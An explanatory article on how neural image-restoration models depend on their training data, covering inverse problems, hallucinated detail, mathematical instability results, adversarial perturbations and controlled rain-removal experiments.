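# How Learned Image Restoration Fails on Unfamiliar Inputs, and What This Means for Security

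## How restoration networks work and why they depend on training data

Image restoration means estimating an image from a damaged or incomplete record of it, such as a noisy or blurred photograph, a thumbnail, or raw medical scanner readings that a computer must turn into a picture. For decades engineers wrote the rules for this by hand. Since the mid-2010s they have increasingly trained neural networks on large collections of example images instead. A network trained for this purpose is called a restoration model.

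These models are in everyday use. The survey *Deep Learning Techniques for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Ongie, Jalal and colleagues, 2020) reports that by April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved General Electric's TrueFidelity, which reconstructs computed tomography (CT) scans with a neural network. Heckel (2020) noted that learned restoration was also starting to appear in the iPhone. Satellite operators use it to sharpen pictures of the ground, and investigators use it to enlarge faces in surveillance footage. Engineers also use restoration models to clean up images before other AI systems, such as object detectors, process them.

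A restoration model often does very well on images like those in its training data. On other images, it may leave the damage in place, add artefacts, or fill in convincing detail that was never in the scene. These failures occur because a degraded image does not contain enough information to determine the original, so the model fills in what is missing based on its training data.

### Many images for one measurement

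Ongie and colleagues write the problem as

y = A(x) + noise

where x is the original image, y is the measurement and A is the process that turns one into the other. In deblurring, A replaces each pixel with a weighted mix of its neighbours. In super-resolution, the enlargement of a small image, A blurs the original and then discards most of its pixels. For a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan A keeps only some of the image's spatial frequencies, and for CT it adds up the density of the body along straight X-ray paths. Restoration means running this backwards, from y to x.

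Denoising is the mild case: A changes nothing and only the noise stands in the way. In most of the other tasks A itself throws information away. A photograph shrunk fourfold in each direction keeps one pixel for every sixteen, so sixteen unknown numbers have to come out of one known number, and infinitely many combinations fit it. (The changes to x that leave y exactly as it was form the null space of A.)

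To get a single answer, a method needs some further assumption about what images look like. Older methods state theirs outright. Bicubic interpolation fills in each new pixel with a fixed weighted average of the sixteen nearest recorded ones, which amounts to assuming that brightness varies smoothly. Sparsity-based reconstruction assumes that the image has a short description: in a suitable system of building blocks, such as wavelets, nearly all of its coefficients are zero. The computer then searches for the x that minimises

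½‖A(x) − y‖² + r(x)

where the first term penalises disagreement with the measurement and r(x) penalises images that need many large coefficients. This can work remarkably well. Accurate recovery from fewer measurements than pixels is possible, as *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using GAN Priors* (2018) recalls, if the image is sparse enough and A meets certain algebraic conditions. The same paper adds that natural images have far richer structure than sparsity captures, and that is the opening for learned methods. Interpolation and sparsity-based reconstruction both count as untrained methods. An engineer may tune their settings on data, but they learn nothing about image content from examples.

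A restoration model replaces the stated assumption with examples. In the usual, supervised form, engineers assemble N pairs of a degraded input yᵢ and the clean image xᵢ behind it, and adjust the parameters of a network f until the average error

(1/N) Σ ‖f(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

is as small as they can make it. Nothing in this formula says what f should return when two different clean images share the same y. The tally of examples decides that.

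### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose a sensor records two neighbouring pixels only as their average, and the reading is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The scene may have been (0, 1), dark on the left and bright on the right, or it may have been (1, 0). The reading is the same. Now suppose that (0, 1) makes up nine tenths of the training data and (1, 0) the remaining tenth. A network that returns (a, b) for this reading has an average squared error of

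0.9 [a² + (b − 1)²] + 0.1 [(a − 1)² + b²]

and this is smallest at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The optimum is simply the average of the training images, weighted by how often each occurs. The table compares it with other possible outputs, giving the squared error summed over both pixels.

| Output for the reading 0.5 | Truth is (0, 1) | Truth is (1, 0) | Average over the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
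| (0.1, 0.9), the squared-error optimum | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the flat answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) every time | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) nine times in ten, otherwise (1, 0) | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.36 |

On data like its training data, the trained network has an average error of 0.18, compared with 0.50 for the flat answer. When the truth is (1, 0), the network's error is 1.62, more than three times the flat answer's 0.50. The flat answer has the lower average error once (1, 0) makes up more than 30% of the images. The mistake can't be detected from the measurement, because the network's output values, 0.1 and 0.9, also average to 0.5.

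An untrained method would give the flat answer here. Interpolation spreads the reading evenly. A method that favors sparsity in the simplest wavelet system, which describes two pixels by their average and their difference, also gives the flat image, because that image needs one nonzero coefficient while (0, 1) and (1, 0) need two each. So untrained methods are also biased, towards smoothness, but their bias does not depend on the choice of training images.

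A network's error can come partly from the restoration problem itself and partly from the training data. On a test set with the proportions reversed, so that nine tenths of it is (1, 0), the network above has an average error of 1.46. A network trained on matching data would return (0.9, 0.1) and still have an average error of 0.18, the lowest that any method can achieve from the reading alone. The restoration problem therefore accounts for 0.18 of the error, and the training data for the other 1.28.

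Researchers usually report closeness to the original as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE)

Here MSE is the squared error averaged over all pixels, and M is the largest possible pixel value, which is 255 in an 8-bit image and 1 in the two-pixel case. A higher score is better, and a drop of 10 dB means the MSE is ten times as large. The network trained mostly on (0, 1) scores 20 dB when the truth is (0, 1) and 0.9 dB when it is (1, 0). The flat answer scores 6.0 dB on both.

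### Blurred averages and sharp guesses

The output (0.1, 0.9) is a washed-out version of an image in the training data, where it never occurs itself. The same thing happens with full-size images. Blau and Michaeli (2017) explain in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that the output with the least expected squared error is the probability-weighted average of every image that could explain the measurement, and that an average of valid images need not be a valid image. For example, a small, blurry patch of grass is compatible with countless arrangements of blades, and their average is a green smear.

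Blau and Michaeli illustrate this with handwritten digits. They drew small images at random from a pool of 54,000 digits and 5,400 blanks, added noise, and computed the restoration with the lowest expected squared error, which was blurry. Returning the single most probable image instead, the strategy in the third row of the table, could avoid the blur, but in their test it turned more and more digits into blanks as the noise rose. Frequency in the data probably explains this result too, because all the blanks are identical and that one image therefore starts with 5,400 times the weight of any particular digit.

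Another way to get sharp output is to train a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Engineers train a second network, the discriminator, to tell restored images from real ones, and they penalise the restoration network whenever the discriminator succeeds. Blur is easy to detect, so training pushes the restoration network towards sharper output. In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) trained such a model, SRGAN, for fourfold enlargement, along with a squared-error network of the same design. They asked 26 people to rate the results from 1 to 5. On a standard set of 100 photographs, bicubic interpolation had a PSNR of 25.94 dB and an average rating of 1.47, while the squared-error network reached 27.58 dB and 2.29. SRGAN was rated 3.56, much closer to the originals' 4.46, but its PSNR was 25.16 dB, which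 means its output matched the originals less closely by that measure than bicubic interpolation did.

Diffusion models, which *Hallucination Score* (2025) describes as the most successful recent models for generative super-resolution, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, using the degraded image as a guide. Different starting noise gives a different restored image. Ideally, each candidate image appears as often as its probability dictates, as in the last row of the table. Every output is then sharp, and the average error is 0.36, exactly twice the minimum. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. Blau and Michaeli proved that, close to the limit of what any method can achieve, improving either realism or accuracy worsens the other.

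The sampling model still depends on its training data. When the truth is (1, 0), it returns a crisp (0, 1) nine times out of ten, for an average error of 1.80, slightly worse than the blurry network's 1.62. The wrong output is sharp, so it no longer looks like an error. *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* (2016) shows a GAN that enlarged a tiny picture of a snake into a picture of water. The paper calls this result obviously wrong but still very plausible given the input, and notes that water is probably likelier than snakes under the image statistics that the model learned. *PULSE* (2020) makes the ambiguity explicit for faces. Its method searches the outputs of a face generator for those that match the given thumbnail when shrunk, and it can find a range of them, so a match is weak evidence of whose face it was.

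SRGAN is also deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. A deterministic model can produce a realistic mixture of sharp outputs only by switching between them in response to slight differences in the input. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) describes a model of this type, trained purely for realism, as behaving erratically, with a high Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which the model can magnify a change in its input).

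### Unfamiliar content and unfamiliar damage

An input can differ from the training data in what it depicts (content shift) or in how it was damaged (degradation shift). Ongie and colleagues give a medical example of each. A patient may have unusual anatomy or a kind of tumour absent from the training scans, or a clinic may apply a model to data from a scanner subtly different from the one used for the training set.

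Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, show an especially clear case of content shift. They trained a network to improve CT reconstructions from a restricted range of angles, using only images of randomly placed ellipses. It worked well on a new ellipse, but when given the scan of a square, it filled in the missing information to match an ellipse. They attribute this to overfitting, which is fair, though the network could make this error only because the restricted angles left information missing. Ongie and colleagues found a milder effect when they inserted a small square into an MRI image and tested three networks whose training data had no such feature. All three recovered the square, but with visible artefacts on either side of it. Content shift therefore does not always erase an unfamiliar object, and the outcome depends on how much information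 about the object remains in the measurement.

Degradation shift can do harm even when the measurement contains all the information needed to restore the image. In the two-pixel example, suppose the sensor now weights the left pixel by 0.7 and the right one by 0.3. The scene (0, 1) then gives a reading of 0.3 and (1, 0) gives 0.7, so anyone who knows the weights can tell the two apart. But the network was trained only on readings of 0.5, so its training did not determine its output for 0.3 or 0.7.

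In super-resolution, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Super-Resolution Networks*, write the standard degradation as

y = (x ⊗ k)↓ₛ + n

that is, blur the image x with a kernel k, keep only every s-th pixel in each direction, and add noise n. A restoration model is "blind" if it has to work without knowing these settings. Liu and colleagues also point out that an ordinary quality score mixes content with degradation: two test sets with the same damage but different pictures give different scores. An experiment has to hold one fixed to learn anything about the other. Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, accordingly treat unfamiliar data and a wrong model of the measurement as separate questions.

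Degradation shift is hard to avoid because training pairs are mostly made artificially. A real blurry photograph rarely comes with a clean version, so engineers usually take clean images and degrade them. Ledig and colleagues shrank 350,000 ImageNet photographs with one bicubic formula. Melnyk and Neumayer describe adding random noise to clean images during training and, for CT, simulating the scanner's readings from finished scans. Real cameras and scanners do not degrade images in exactly these ways. Even a careful simulation usually treats the scene as a grid of pixels, although the real scene is continuous. Specialists call this shortcut the "inverse crime", and Ongie and colleagues note that it can produce ringing artefacts in MRI.

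The obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of artificial damage, which makes more kinds of damage familiar to a network but still leaves others unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues credit two models trained this way, BSRGAN and Real-ESRGAN, with good results across many real photographs. They also report that bicubic interpolation scores lower than trained networks in most cases but performs stably on all kinds of data.

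### Inputs altered on purpose

Content and degradation shift happen by accident. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that somebody has chosen, by optimisation, to make the model's output as wrong as possible. Given a model f, an input y and the true image x, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

‖f(y + δ) − x‖²  subject to  |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j

An attacker with access to the network's parameters can compute how the error responds to each input pixel, nudge all the pixels in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. The limit ε is called the attack budget. A common value is 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, which is hard to notice in most photographs. Even if the attacker changes every pixel by this full amount, the altered input still matches the original at 30 dB PSNR. An attack result means little unless ε is reported, because a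 large enough ε lets the attacker replace the input with a different picture, and then any restoration method would fail.

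## What mathematics says about instability

An attack budget limits how far an input may move. How far the output can move in response depends on the model, and the Lipschitz constant measures this. It is the smallest number K for which

‖f(y₁) − f(y₂)‖ ≤ K ‖y₁ − y₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs y₁ and y₂, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With K = 2, a model can at most double a change in its input. In the two-pixel example, where a sensor records only the average of two pixels, the flat answer repeats the reading in both pixels. A change of 0.01 in the reading moves each pixel by 0.01, which is a change of length 0.014, so K is √2, or about 1.4.

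Mathematicians have proved that K must be large for a model that accurately recovers different images from nearly identical measurements. They have also proved this for a deterministic model whose outputs are both highly realistic and faithful to the input.

### Two images with almost the same measurement

In the two-pixel example, the scene (0, 1) gives a reading of 0.50 and the scene (1, 0.02) gives 0.51. The readings differ by 0.01, which is less than 3 of 255 brightness levels. The images are close to opposites, and the distance between them is √(1² + 0.98²) = 1.40. A method that recovers both scenes therefore turns an input change of 0.01 into an output change of 1.40, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 140. This is true regardless of the method's design or training, because the calculation uses only the two images and their readings. If sensor noise pushes the first reading from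 0.50 to 0.51, the method returns the wrong scene.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) prove the general version in *The troublesome kernel* ("kernel" is another word for the null space). They have since revised the paper's title and text. The 2025 version in *SIAM Review* offers explanations that apply to any reconstruction method, and most of its theorems are stated without reference to neural networks.

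The central one runs as follows. Let f be a continuous method that recovers an image x to within an error of η. Let x′ be a second image whose measurements differ from those of x by at most η, and suppose that f returns some image x″ for it, again to within η. Then for inputs in a region around the measurements of x, f magnifies some small change by at least

(‖x − x″‖ − 2η) / η

With η = 0.01 and x″ = x′, the two-pixel scenes give 138. This is lower than 140 because each output is allowed some error.

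The same reasoning limits how accurate a stable method can be. The output of a method with K = 10 can change by at most 0.10 between the two readings, so its errors on the two scenes must add up to at least 1.30, and at least one must be 0.65 or more. The flat answer, with K = 1.4, has errors of 0.71 and 0.69.

The image x″ need not equal x′, which matters for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model correctly returns (0, 1) from the reading 0.50, but returns roughly (1, 0.02) for the very similar scene (0.02, 1), which gives 0.51. The magnification is again about 140. Gottschling and colleagues note that such uneven performance can occur whenever one image is in the training set and the other is only close to it. A model that does far better on its training images than on very similar images is therefore unstable around those training images too.

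An experiment with three networks illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and stability. All three were trained on the same images, to reconstruct them from about 17% of their spatial frequencies. The network trained on noiseless measurements was the most accurate and the least stable against worst-case noise. The one trained on very noisy measurements was the most stable and the least accurate.

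### Stable methods that invent detail

A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent hallucination. Suppose a method with K = 2 returns the scene (1, 0.02) to within 0.01. When the scene is (0, 1) instead, the reading changes by 0.01, so the output changes by at most 0.02. The method is stable, but its output is still within 0.03 of (1, 0.02), which is not the true scene.

In the general form, suppose a method recovers an image containing some detail to within δ, and the detail changes the measurements by at most δ. Gottschling and colleagues prove that the method must then add the detail when it reconstructs the same image without it. Even if noise of length δ disturbs the measurements, the result differs from the image with the detail by at most (1 + 2K)δ.

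They also produced the effect on purpose. They inserted a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure into a brain image and trained a network to recover the image from 20% of its spatial frequencies. The figure lay in the null space, while the thumb had a large effect on the measurements. When they gave the network the measurements of the plain brain image, it added Mickey Mouse but correctly left out the thumb. In a CT reconstruction from 50 angles, another network wrongly added the letters "SIAM" in the same way. Since the researchers planted these details and trained the networks to reproduce them, the tests confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it operates by accident. However, the null space where this can happen is large. A 256 × 256-pixel MRI image has 65,536 unknowns, and a scan that takes a quarter as many measurements leaves a null space of 49,152 dimensions.

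Another of their theorems applies to any network with a small error on a finite set of images, which may include the test set as well as the training set, and to any detail with a small enough effect on the measurements. It states that there are infinitely many larger collections, each containing the finite set, on which the network nearly always hallucinates this detail when given an image from outside the finite set. The proof constructs these collections to suit the network, and the theorem does not imply that real brain scans form such a collection. It does rule out a guarantee based on test scores alone. The theorem also states that for each of these collections there is an algorithm that builds networks which accurately recover every image in it. The algorithm relies on information about the collection that the finite set does not supply, and it builds a separate network for each measurement.

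Gottschling and colleagues also prove that for a great many collections of images, a method with a small error on the training set cannot also have the lowest possible worst-case error on the collection. If the only possible scenes are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which share the reading 0.50, the flat answer (0.50, 0.50) has a worst-case error of 0.71, the lowest of any deterministic method. A network trained to reproduce (0, 1) exactly gives that same answer when the scene is (1, 0), so its worst-case error is 1.41, twice as large.

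These theorems usually do not apply to sparsity-based reconstruction, provided that A satisfies the robust null space property. Roughly, this means that two clearly different sparse images never produce nearly identical measurements. More generally, a method with Lipschitz constant K can recover every image in a collection exactly only if no two of the images differ by more than K times the difference between their measurements. Sparse methods meet this condition by giving up accuracy on images that are not sparse, a restriction that training for low error alone does not impose. Even so, Gottschling and colleagues cite several experiments in which sparse methods were also sensitive to worst-case noise, though arguably less so than some learned methods.

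### Regions of bad inputs and random noise

If a restoration method is continuous, each bad input is surrounded by others. For example, a method that returns roughly (1, 0.02) for the reading 0.51 also does so for readings slightly above and below it. Gottschling and colleagues prove that, for full-size images, each bad perturbation is surrounded by a ball of others that also cause failure, both on the original image and on all images sufficiently close to it. The theorem does not give the size of these balls.

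Random noise can therefore cause the same failures. If the noise has a probability density that is positive everywhere, as Gaussian noise does, it has a nonzero probability of landing in a bad region. The paper also shows that for any probability below 100%, some Gaussian distribution with a mean of length at most η causes the failure at least that often. Such high probabilities are mostly due to the mean, which shifts the readings toward the bad region. Suppose the two-pixel method returns the wrong scene for readings between 0.505 and 0.515, while the true scene gives 0.50. The table shows how often Gaussian noise then produces the wrong scene.

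| Mean of the noise | Standard deviation | Chance of the wrong scene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 24% |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0.001 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 99% |

Noise with a mean of 0.01 is in effect an adversarial perturbation with random variation added. There is no reason to expect ordinary sensor noise to point in the harmful direction, and in high dimensions it rarely does so by chance. Noise spread evenly over 16,384 measurements typically has only about 1/128 of its length along any one direction. The paper acknowledges that its general result does not establish how small the variance can be.

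A more specialised theorem addresses this for measurements that are a selection of coefficients from a unitary transform, such as the spatial frequencies in a simplified model of MRI. As the number of measurements grows, the variance of the noise can shrink towards zero while the probability of a large output change approaches 1. But the theorem still requires the mean of the noise to be close to the difference between the measurements of two images, and it requires the method to reconstruct a neighbourhood of the second image as something far from the first.

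Gottschling and colleagues give one example of each kind of noise. For AUTOMAP, an MRI reconstruction network, they used noise whose mean came from worst-case perturbations computed for a different image, which produced artefacts that any practitioner would notice. For another network, DeepMRI-net, zero-mean noise removed a feature from the image, and the output still looked realistic. Undirected noise can therefore do harm, but one example of each kind does not show how often. The theorems do not show this either, because a Lipschitz constant depends only on the worst pair of inputs, not on how common such pairs are.

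### Realism in a model without randomness

In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad derive instability from realism instead of accuracy. Let X be a random image, Y its degraded measurement and X̂ = f(Y) the output of a deterministic model. Their theorem compares the joint law of (X̂, Y), meaning the probability distribution of pairs of output and input, with the joint law of (X, Y), the pairs of true image and input. The two can match only if the outputs look like real images and also fit the inputs they came from. The gap between them is the Wasserstein distance W, which is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem states that

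Lip(X̂) ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

where Lip(X̂) is the Lipschitz constant of f. The positive constants m₁ and m₂ depend on the images, the degradation and an upper limit on W fixed in advance, but not on the model. The only condition on the degradation is that it must not be invertible, so that the measurement leaves some uncertainty about the image. Cutting W to a quarter doubles the first term, and as W approaches zero the Lipschitz constant has to grow without limit.

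The proof is based on the inputs in a small ball around some measurement. The true images behind these inputs still vary widely, because the measurement does not determine the image. If the model's pairs of measurement and output are to resemble the true pairs of measurement and image, its outputs over the ball must vary about as widely. The ball therefore contains two inputs that are close together but have outputs far apart, which forces a large Lipschitz constant. The closer the two joint laws are, the smaller the ball can be, and the larger the constant.

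The paper's toy case replaces the image with a single number, X, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The observed value is Y = X + N, where N is independent noise with the same distribution. The table compares the true X with estimates that several methods compute from Y.

| Estimate of X | Standard deviation | Correlation with Y | Mean squared error | Lipschitz constant |
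|---|---|---|---|---|
| True X, for comparison | 1.00 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Y/2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y/√2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Rapidly oscillating function | about 1 | about 0.71 | about 1 | grows without limit |

The least-squares answer, Y/2, is very stable, but its values have too little spread, which is the one-dimensional counterpart of blur. Multiplying Y by 1/√2 instead reproduces the distribution of X exactly, with almost no loss of stability, so realism alone does not force instability here. But Y/√2 has the wrong relation to the input. Subtracting it from Y should leave noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the remainder has a standard deviation of only 0.41 and is perfectly correlated with the estimate.

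For a given value y, the true X is normally distributed around y/2 with a standard deviation of 0.71. A deterministic function gives only one output for each y, so it can imitate this distribution only by sweeping up and down through it as y changes slightly. A function that covers the middle 95% of the distribution within every interval of width 0.1 has an average absolute slope of about 28.

Geometry gives a lower bound on how steep any such function must be. With Y on the horizontal axis and X on the vertical, all the model's pairs lie on the graph of f. If f has Lipschitz constant K, a true pair at vertical distance d from the graph is at least d/√(1 + K²) away from every point on it. The vertical distance averages at least 0.56 for any f, so W is at least 0.56/√(1 + K²). Reducing W to 0.1 requires a K of at least 5.5, and reducing it to 0.01 requires at least 56. Ohayon and colleagues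 found the same pattern when they trained a network on this problem with a GAN loss on the pairs and a penalty for responding to small random changes in the input. As they weakened the penalty, the joint laws moved closer together and the learned function became more erratic.

### Measurements on super-resolution models

Ohayon and colleagues then tested 14 published models for fourfold enlargement, including Real-ESRGAN, BSRGAN and two versions of SwinIR, one trained for realism and the other for pixel accuracy. They used 100 photographs and three kinds of degradation. They attacked each input by changing each pixel by at most one of 255 brightness levels, so the altered input had a PSNR of at least 48 dB relative to the original. They divided the change in the output by the change in the input and averaged this ratio over all images. The average is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant,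 and it is more informative than the constant because a single extreme input cannot dominate it.

To estimate the distance between the joint laws, they cut inputs and outputs into 46,500 matching pairs of patches and passed them through an image-recognition network. They compared the statistics of the resulting features with those for pairs of inputs and true images. For all three degradations, the models with the smaller distance had the larger magnification.

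The evidence is good, but the main plots make it look tidier than it is because they omit the models that lay too far from the trend (an appendix includes them). These outliers need not contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, since a model may well be both unrealistic and unstable. The theorem needs no experimental test, but it asserts that m₁ and m₂ exist without giving their values, so it cannot be used on its own to determine whether existing models are realistic enough for the bound to matter. The measured trend suggests that they are, although the distance between features is only a stand-in for W. All the highly realistic models in the comparison were GAN-based, so it provides no direct evidence about other kinds.

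When several images fit the measurement, a small change to the input may move the model from one plausible answer to another, so a large change in the output is not always an error. Ohayon and colleagues exploited this in GFPGAN, a face restoration model. They searched for slightly altered inputs whose outputs were far from all the outputs found so far, and obtained a series of faces with different hair textures and even different apparent genders, all seemingly compatible with the same degraded picture. But an attacker can choose among these faces, and Ohayon and colleagues show that this can mislead a classifier that takes the restored face as input.

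The theorem does not cover models that use fresh random numbers for each output, as diffusion models usually do. In the toy case, let Z be a standard normal number drawn anew for each restoration. The estimate Y/2 + Z/√2 then matches the joint law exactly, so W is zero, yet its slope for any fixed Z is only 0.5. The squared error again doubles, from 0.50 to 1.00. Whether randomness also helps against real attacks has to be tested experimentally. The argument from two similar measurements, however, still applies to random methods. A sampler that nearly always returned (0, 1) for the reading 0.50 and (1, 0.02) for 0.51 would change its output as abruptly as a deterministic method.

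### Conditions under which stable networks exist

Lerma Pineda and Petersen (2022), in *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems*, respond directly to this pessimistic work. They accept that very accurate networks tend to be unstable even under tiny amounts of noise, and aim instead for outputs that are robust relative to the noise level. They assume that no two possible solutions have the same noiseless measurements and that the solutions belong to a restricted set, which a limited number of parameters can describe. Under some further technical conditions, enough measurements then guarantee a constant C such that

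‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ C ‖F(x₁) − F(x₂)‖

for any two solutions in the set, where F is the measurement process. This inequality excludes pairs like (0, 1) and (1, 0.02) unless C is at least 140. The positive and negative theorems are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about which assumption fits a given application.

Under these assumptions, they prove that a network exists which approximates the true inverse to any desired accuracy and also dampens random noise. If D is the number of measurements and d the number of dimensions in which the noiseless measurements can vary, the expected squared change in the output is at most proportional to

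(expected squared length of the noise) × d/D

With d = 10 and D = 1,000, for example, the factor d/D is one hundredth. The factor arises because Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all D directions, and the network can discard the part that points away from the d directions in which real measurements vary. This works only if the noise is small enough, and the constant of proportionality depends on how steep the true inverse is. The guarantee on network size also becomes weak when d is large, because it allows a number of parameters proportional to ε⁻ᵈ for an error of ε. With d = 10, reducing the error tenfold multiplies that number by ten billion.

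Lerma Pineda and Petersen also prove that training on randomly perturbed data can find such a network, at least in principle. In their numerical tests, ordinary gradient-based training found networks with the predicted stability in many cases. The problems they study include recovering a coefficient in an equation for a bending beam and inferring a distribution of mass from gravity measurements. Photographs and medical scans may need a far larger d, if they fit such a description at all.

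The damping also applies only to random noise. An attacker would put the whole perturbation into the d directions the network has to respond to, where nothing dampens it, and the output would change as much as the steepness of the true inverse allows. This limit is still finite, and it is useful if C is small.

A trained model's assumption about the possible solutions comes largely from its training examples. Suppose the right pixel is white in every training image for the two-pixel sensor. The left pixel is then 2y − 1, where y is the reading. A network can learn this rule, which has a Lipschitz constant of only 2 and makes no errors on images of that kind. But when the scene is (1, 0), the reading is 0.50 and the network returns (0, 1).

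## Controlled tests on kinds of damage absent from training

The theorems show that accurate or realistic models can be unstable, but not how a trained model responds to an ordinary change in the damage. To find that out, researchers train a model on one kind of damage and test it on another. Some of the clearest of these experiments concern rain. In *Networks are Slacking Off*, Gu, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained networks to remove artificial rain from pictures. *Revisiting the Generalization Problem of Low-level Vision Models* (Hu, You and colleagues, 2025), by a team with some of the same members, extended the work to noise and blur. In these tests, the model typically fails by returning the picture with the rain still in it.

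### Rain made by a different program

Artificial rain suits such a test because it simply adds to the picture:

I = B + R

Here B is the clean background, R is an image of bright streaks on black, and I is the rainy picture. Whoever creates the rainy picture knows both parts, can make either one simpler or more varied, and can check afterwards what a model did to each.

The researchers built training sets with 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 background patches of 128 × 128 pixels, plus one set of 30,000. They drew the patches from four collections (faces, natural photographs, comics and buildings) and added rain generated by one program, which was set to produce a narrow, medium or wide range of streaks. The test rain came from a different program but looks much like the training rain. The test backgrounds were also new but always came from the same collection as the training backgrounds.

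Whole-image PSNR would be a poor guide here. Suppose that streaks cover 5% of a picture and make every pixel they touch 50 brightness levels too bright. A model that returns the picture unchanged has a mean squared error of 0.05 × 50² = 125, which is a PSNR of 27.2 dB. A model that removes every streak but leaves the whole picture 12 levels too dark has an error of 144 and a PSNR of 26.5 dB, so the model that did nothing wins. Gu and colleagues therefore score the two regions separately:

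E_R = √ mean (output − rainy input)², over the pixels under streaks

E_B = √ mean (output − clean background)², over all other pixels

An E_R of zero means the streaks are unchanged. A high E_R is supposed to mean good removal, and a low E_B means a well-preserved background. But E_R counts any change to a streak pixel as removal, even a wrong one, so the example pictures in both papers are a necessary check on the numbers.

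Models trained on only eight patches removed the unseen rain. Removal got worse as the number of patches rose, and with medium rain it had almost entirely failed by 256 patches. Very little changed between 1,024 and 30,000 patches. The pattern held for three quite different network designs and all four collections. More varied training rain delayed the failure, as this table shows for one of the networks.

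| Training rain | Streak width | Streak length | Direction | Backgrounds at which removal of unseen rain broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 5 | 30–31 | within 5° of vertical | 16 |
| Medium range | 5, 7 or 9 | 20–40 | within 30° | about 64 |
| Wide range | 1 to 9 | 5–60 | within 70° | more than 512 |

The exact point at which models stop generalising is a little unclear for medium rain. Gu and colleagues put the upper limit at 64 patches, while Hu and colleagues describe the same setting as a failure. With 30,000 patches, rain removal was poor for all three ranges.

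Missing information doesn't explain these failures, because the test rain hides the same amount of the background whether a network was trained on 30,000 patches or eight.

### Learning whichever part is simpler

A network can lower its training error by learning what the streaks look like and subtracting them, or by learning what backgrounds look like and outputting only that. Both papers argue that training settles on whichever is easier. With thousands of varied backgrounds and one style of rain, the rain is easier to learn, and the network then leaves in streaks of other styles because it doesn't recognise them. With eight backgrounds, the backgrounds are easier to learn, and the network removes whatever does not look like background, including styles of rain absent from training. Hu and colleagues call this shortcut learning, a term from research on image classifiers.

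Hu and colleagues also varied the sharpness of the backgrounds while keeping their number at 10,000. This answers fairly well the objection that the number of images matters for some other reason, such as a network trained on eight patches seeing each of them far more often. They sorted natural photographs by how strongly an edge filter responded to them, then trained SwinIR, one of the three network designs, separately on soft, medium and sharp backgrounds. The network trained on soft backgrounds removed unseen rain best at every stage of training, while the other two settled into poor removal within the first 5,000 of 100,000 training steps. The competition was also visible over time in the soft-background network, where unseen rain began to show through as the backgrounds it produced got sharper with further training.

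The type of picture also matters. Removal began to worsen somewhere between 8 and 16 patches with faces, but only past 32 with comics and buildings. Ranking the four collections by a published measure of structural complexity gives the order this explanation predicts, though four is a small sample.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-dimensional task, in which the clean signal is a wave

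y = 10 cos(cπx/10), for x from −10 to 10

that completes c full cycles, and the damage is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They trained a small five-layer network on 10,000 noisy segments of a single wave, and then changed either the noise or the wave.

| Training wave | Mean squared error on the same wave with noise of mean 10 and spread 5 | Output for a different wave with familiar noise |
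|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 0.35 | resembles the one-cycle training wave |
| 8 cycles | 49.8 | follows the new wave |

An error of 49.8 means the output is typically off by about 7 on a wave of height 10. As the theory predicts, only the network trained on the simple wave handles very strange noise.

The one-cycle network copes with strange noise because it draws more or less the same wave whatever the input is. Given an eight-cycle wave, it still returns something like its training wave (last column), which is a small-scale hallucination. It depends on its training data as much as the other network does, but for the content rather than the damage. The rain experiments can reveal only part of this weakness. Their test backgrounds came from the same collections as the training backgrounds, so a network trained on eight patches of faces never had to restore a building.

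### The price of simpler backgrounds

Networks perform worse on unfamiliar damage even within one collection. The next table gives the results for RCDNet, a published rain-removal network, on a standard set of artificial rain absent from its training.

| Backgrounds | Training rain | E_R (higher is better) | E_B (lower is better) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | medium | 26.6 | 5.4 | 28.5 dB |
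| 64 | medium | 45.5 | 14.8 | 25.3 dB |
| 128 | wide | 44.7 | 13.7 | 26.1 dB |
| 256 | wide | 40.4 | 8.5 | 29.1 dB |

Cutting the number of backgrounds from 30,000 to 64 greatly improved the removal of rain but nearly tripled the background error, and PSNR fell by 3 dB. For a ResNet, a plainer network, it fell from 25.2 to 20.9 dB. Anyone choosing by PSNR would have kept the network that leaves more rain in the picture. That choice would be defensible, because the alternative does damage the background. Gu and colleagues also noticed artefacts in the backgrounds of their output on real rainy photographs.

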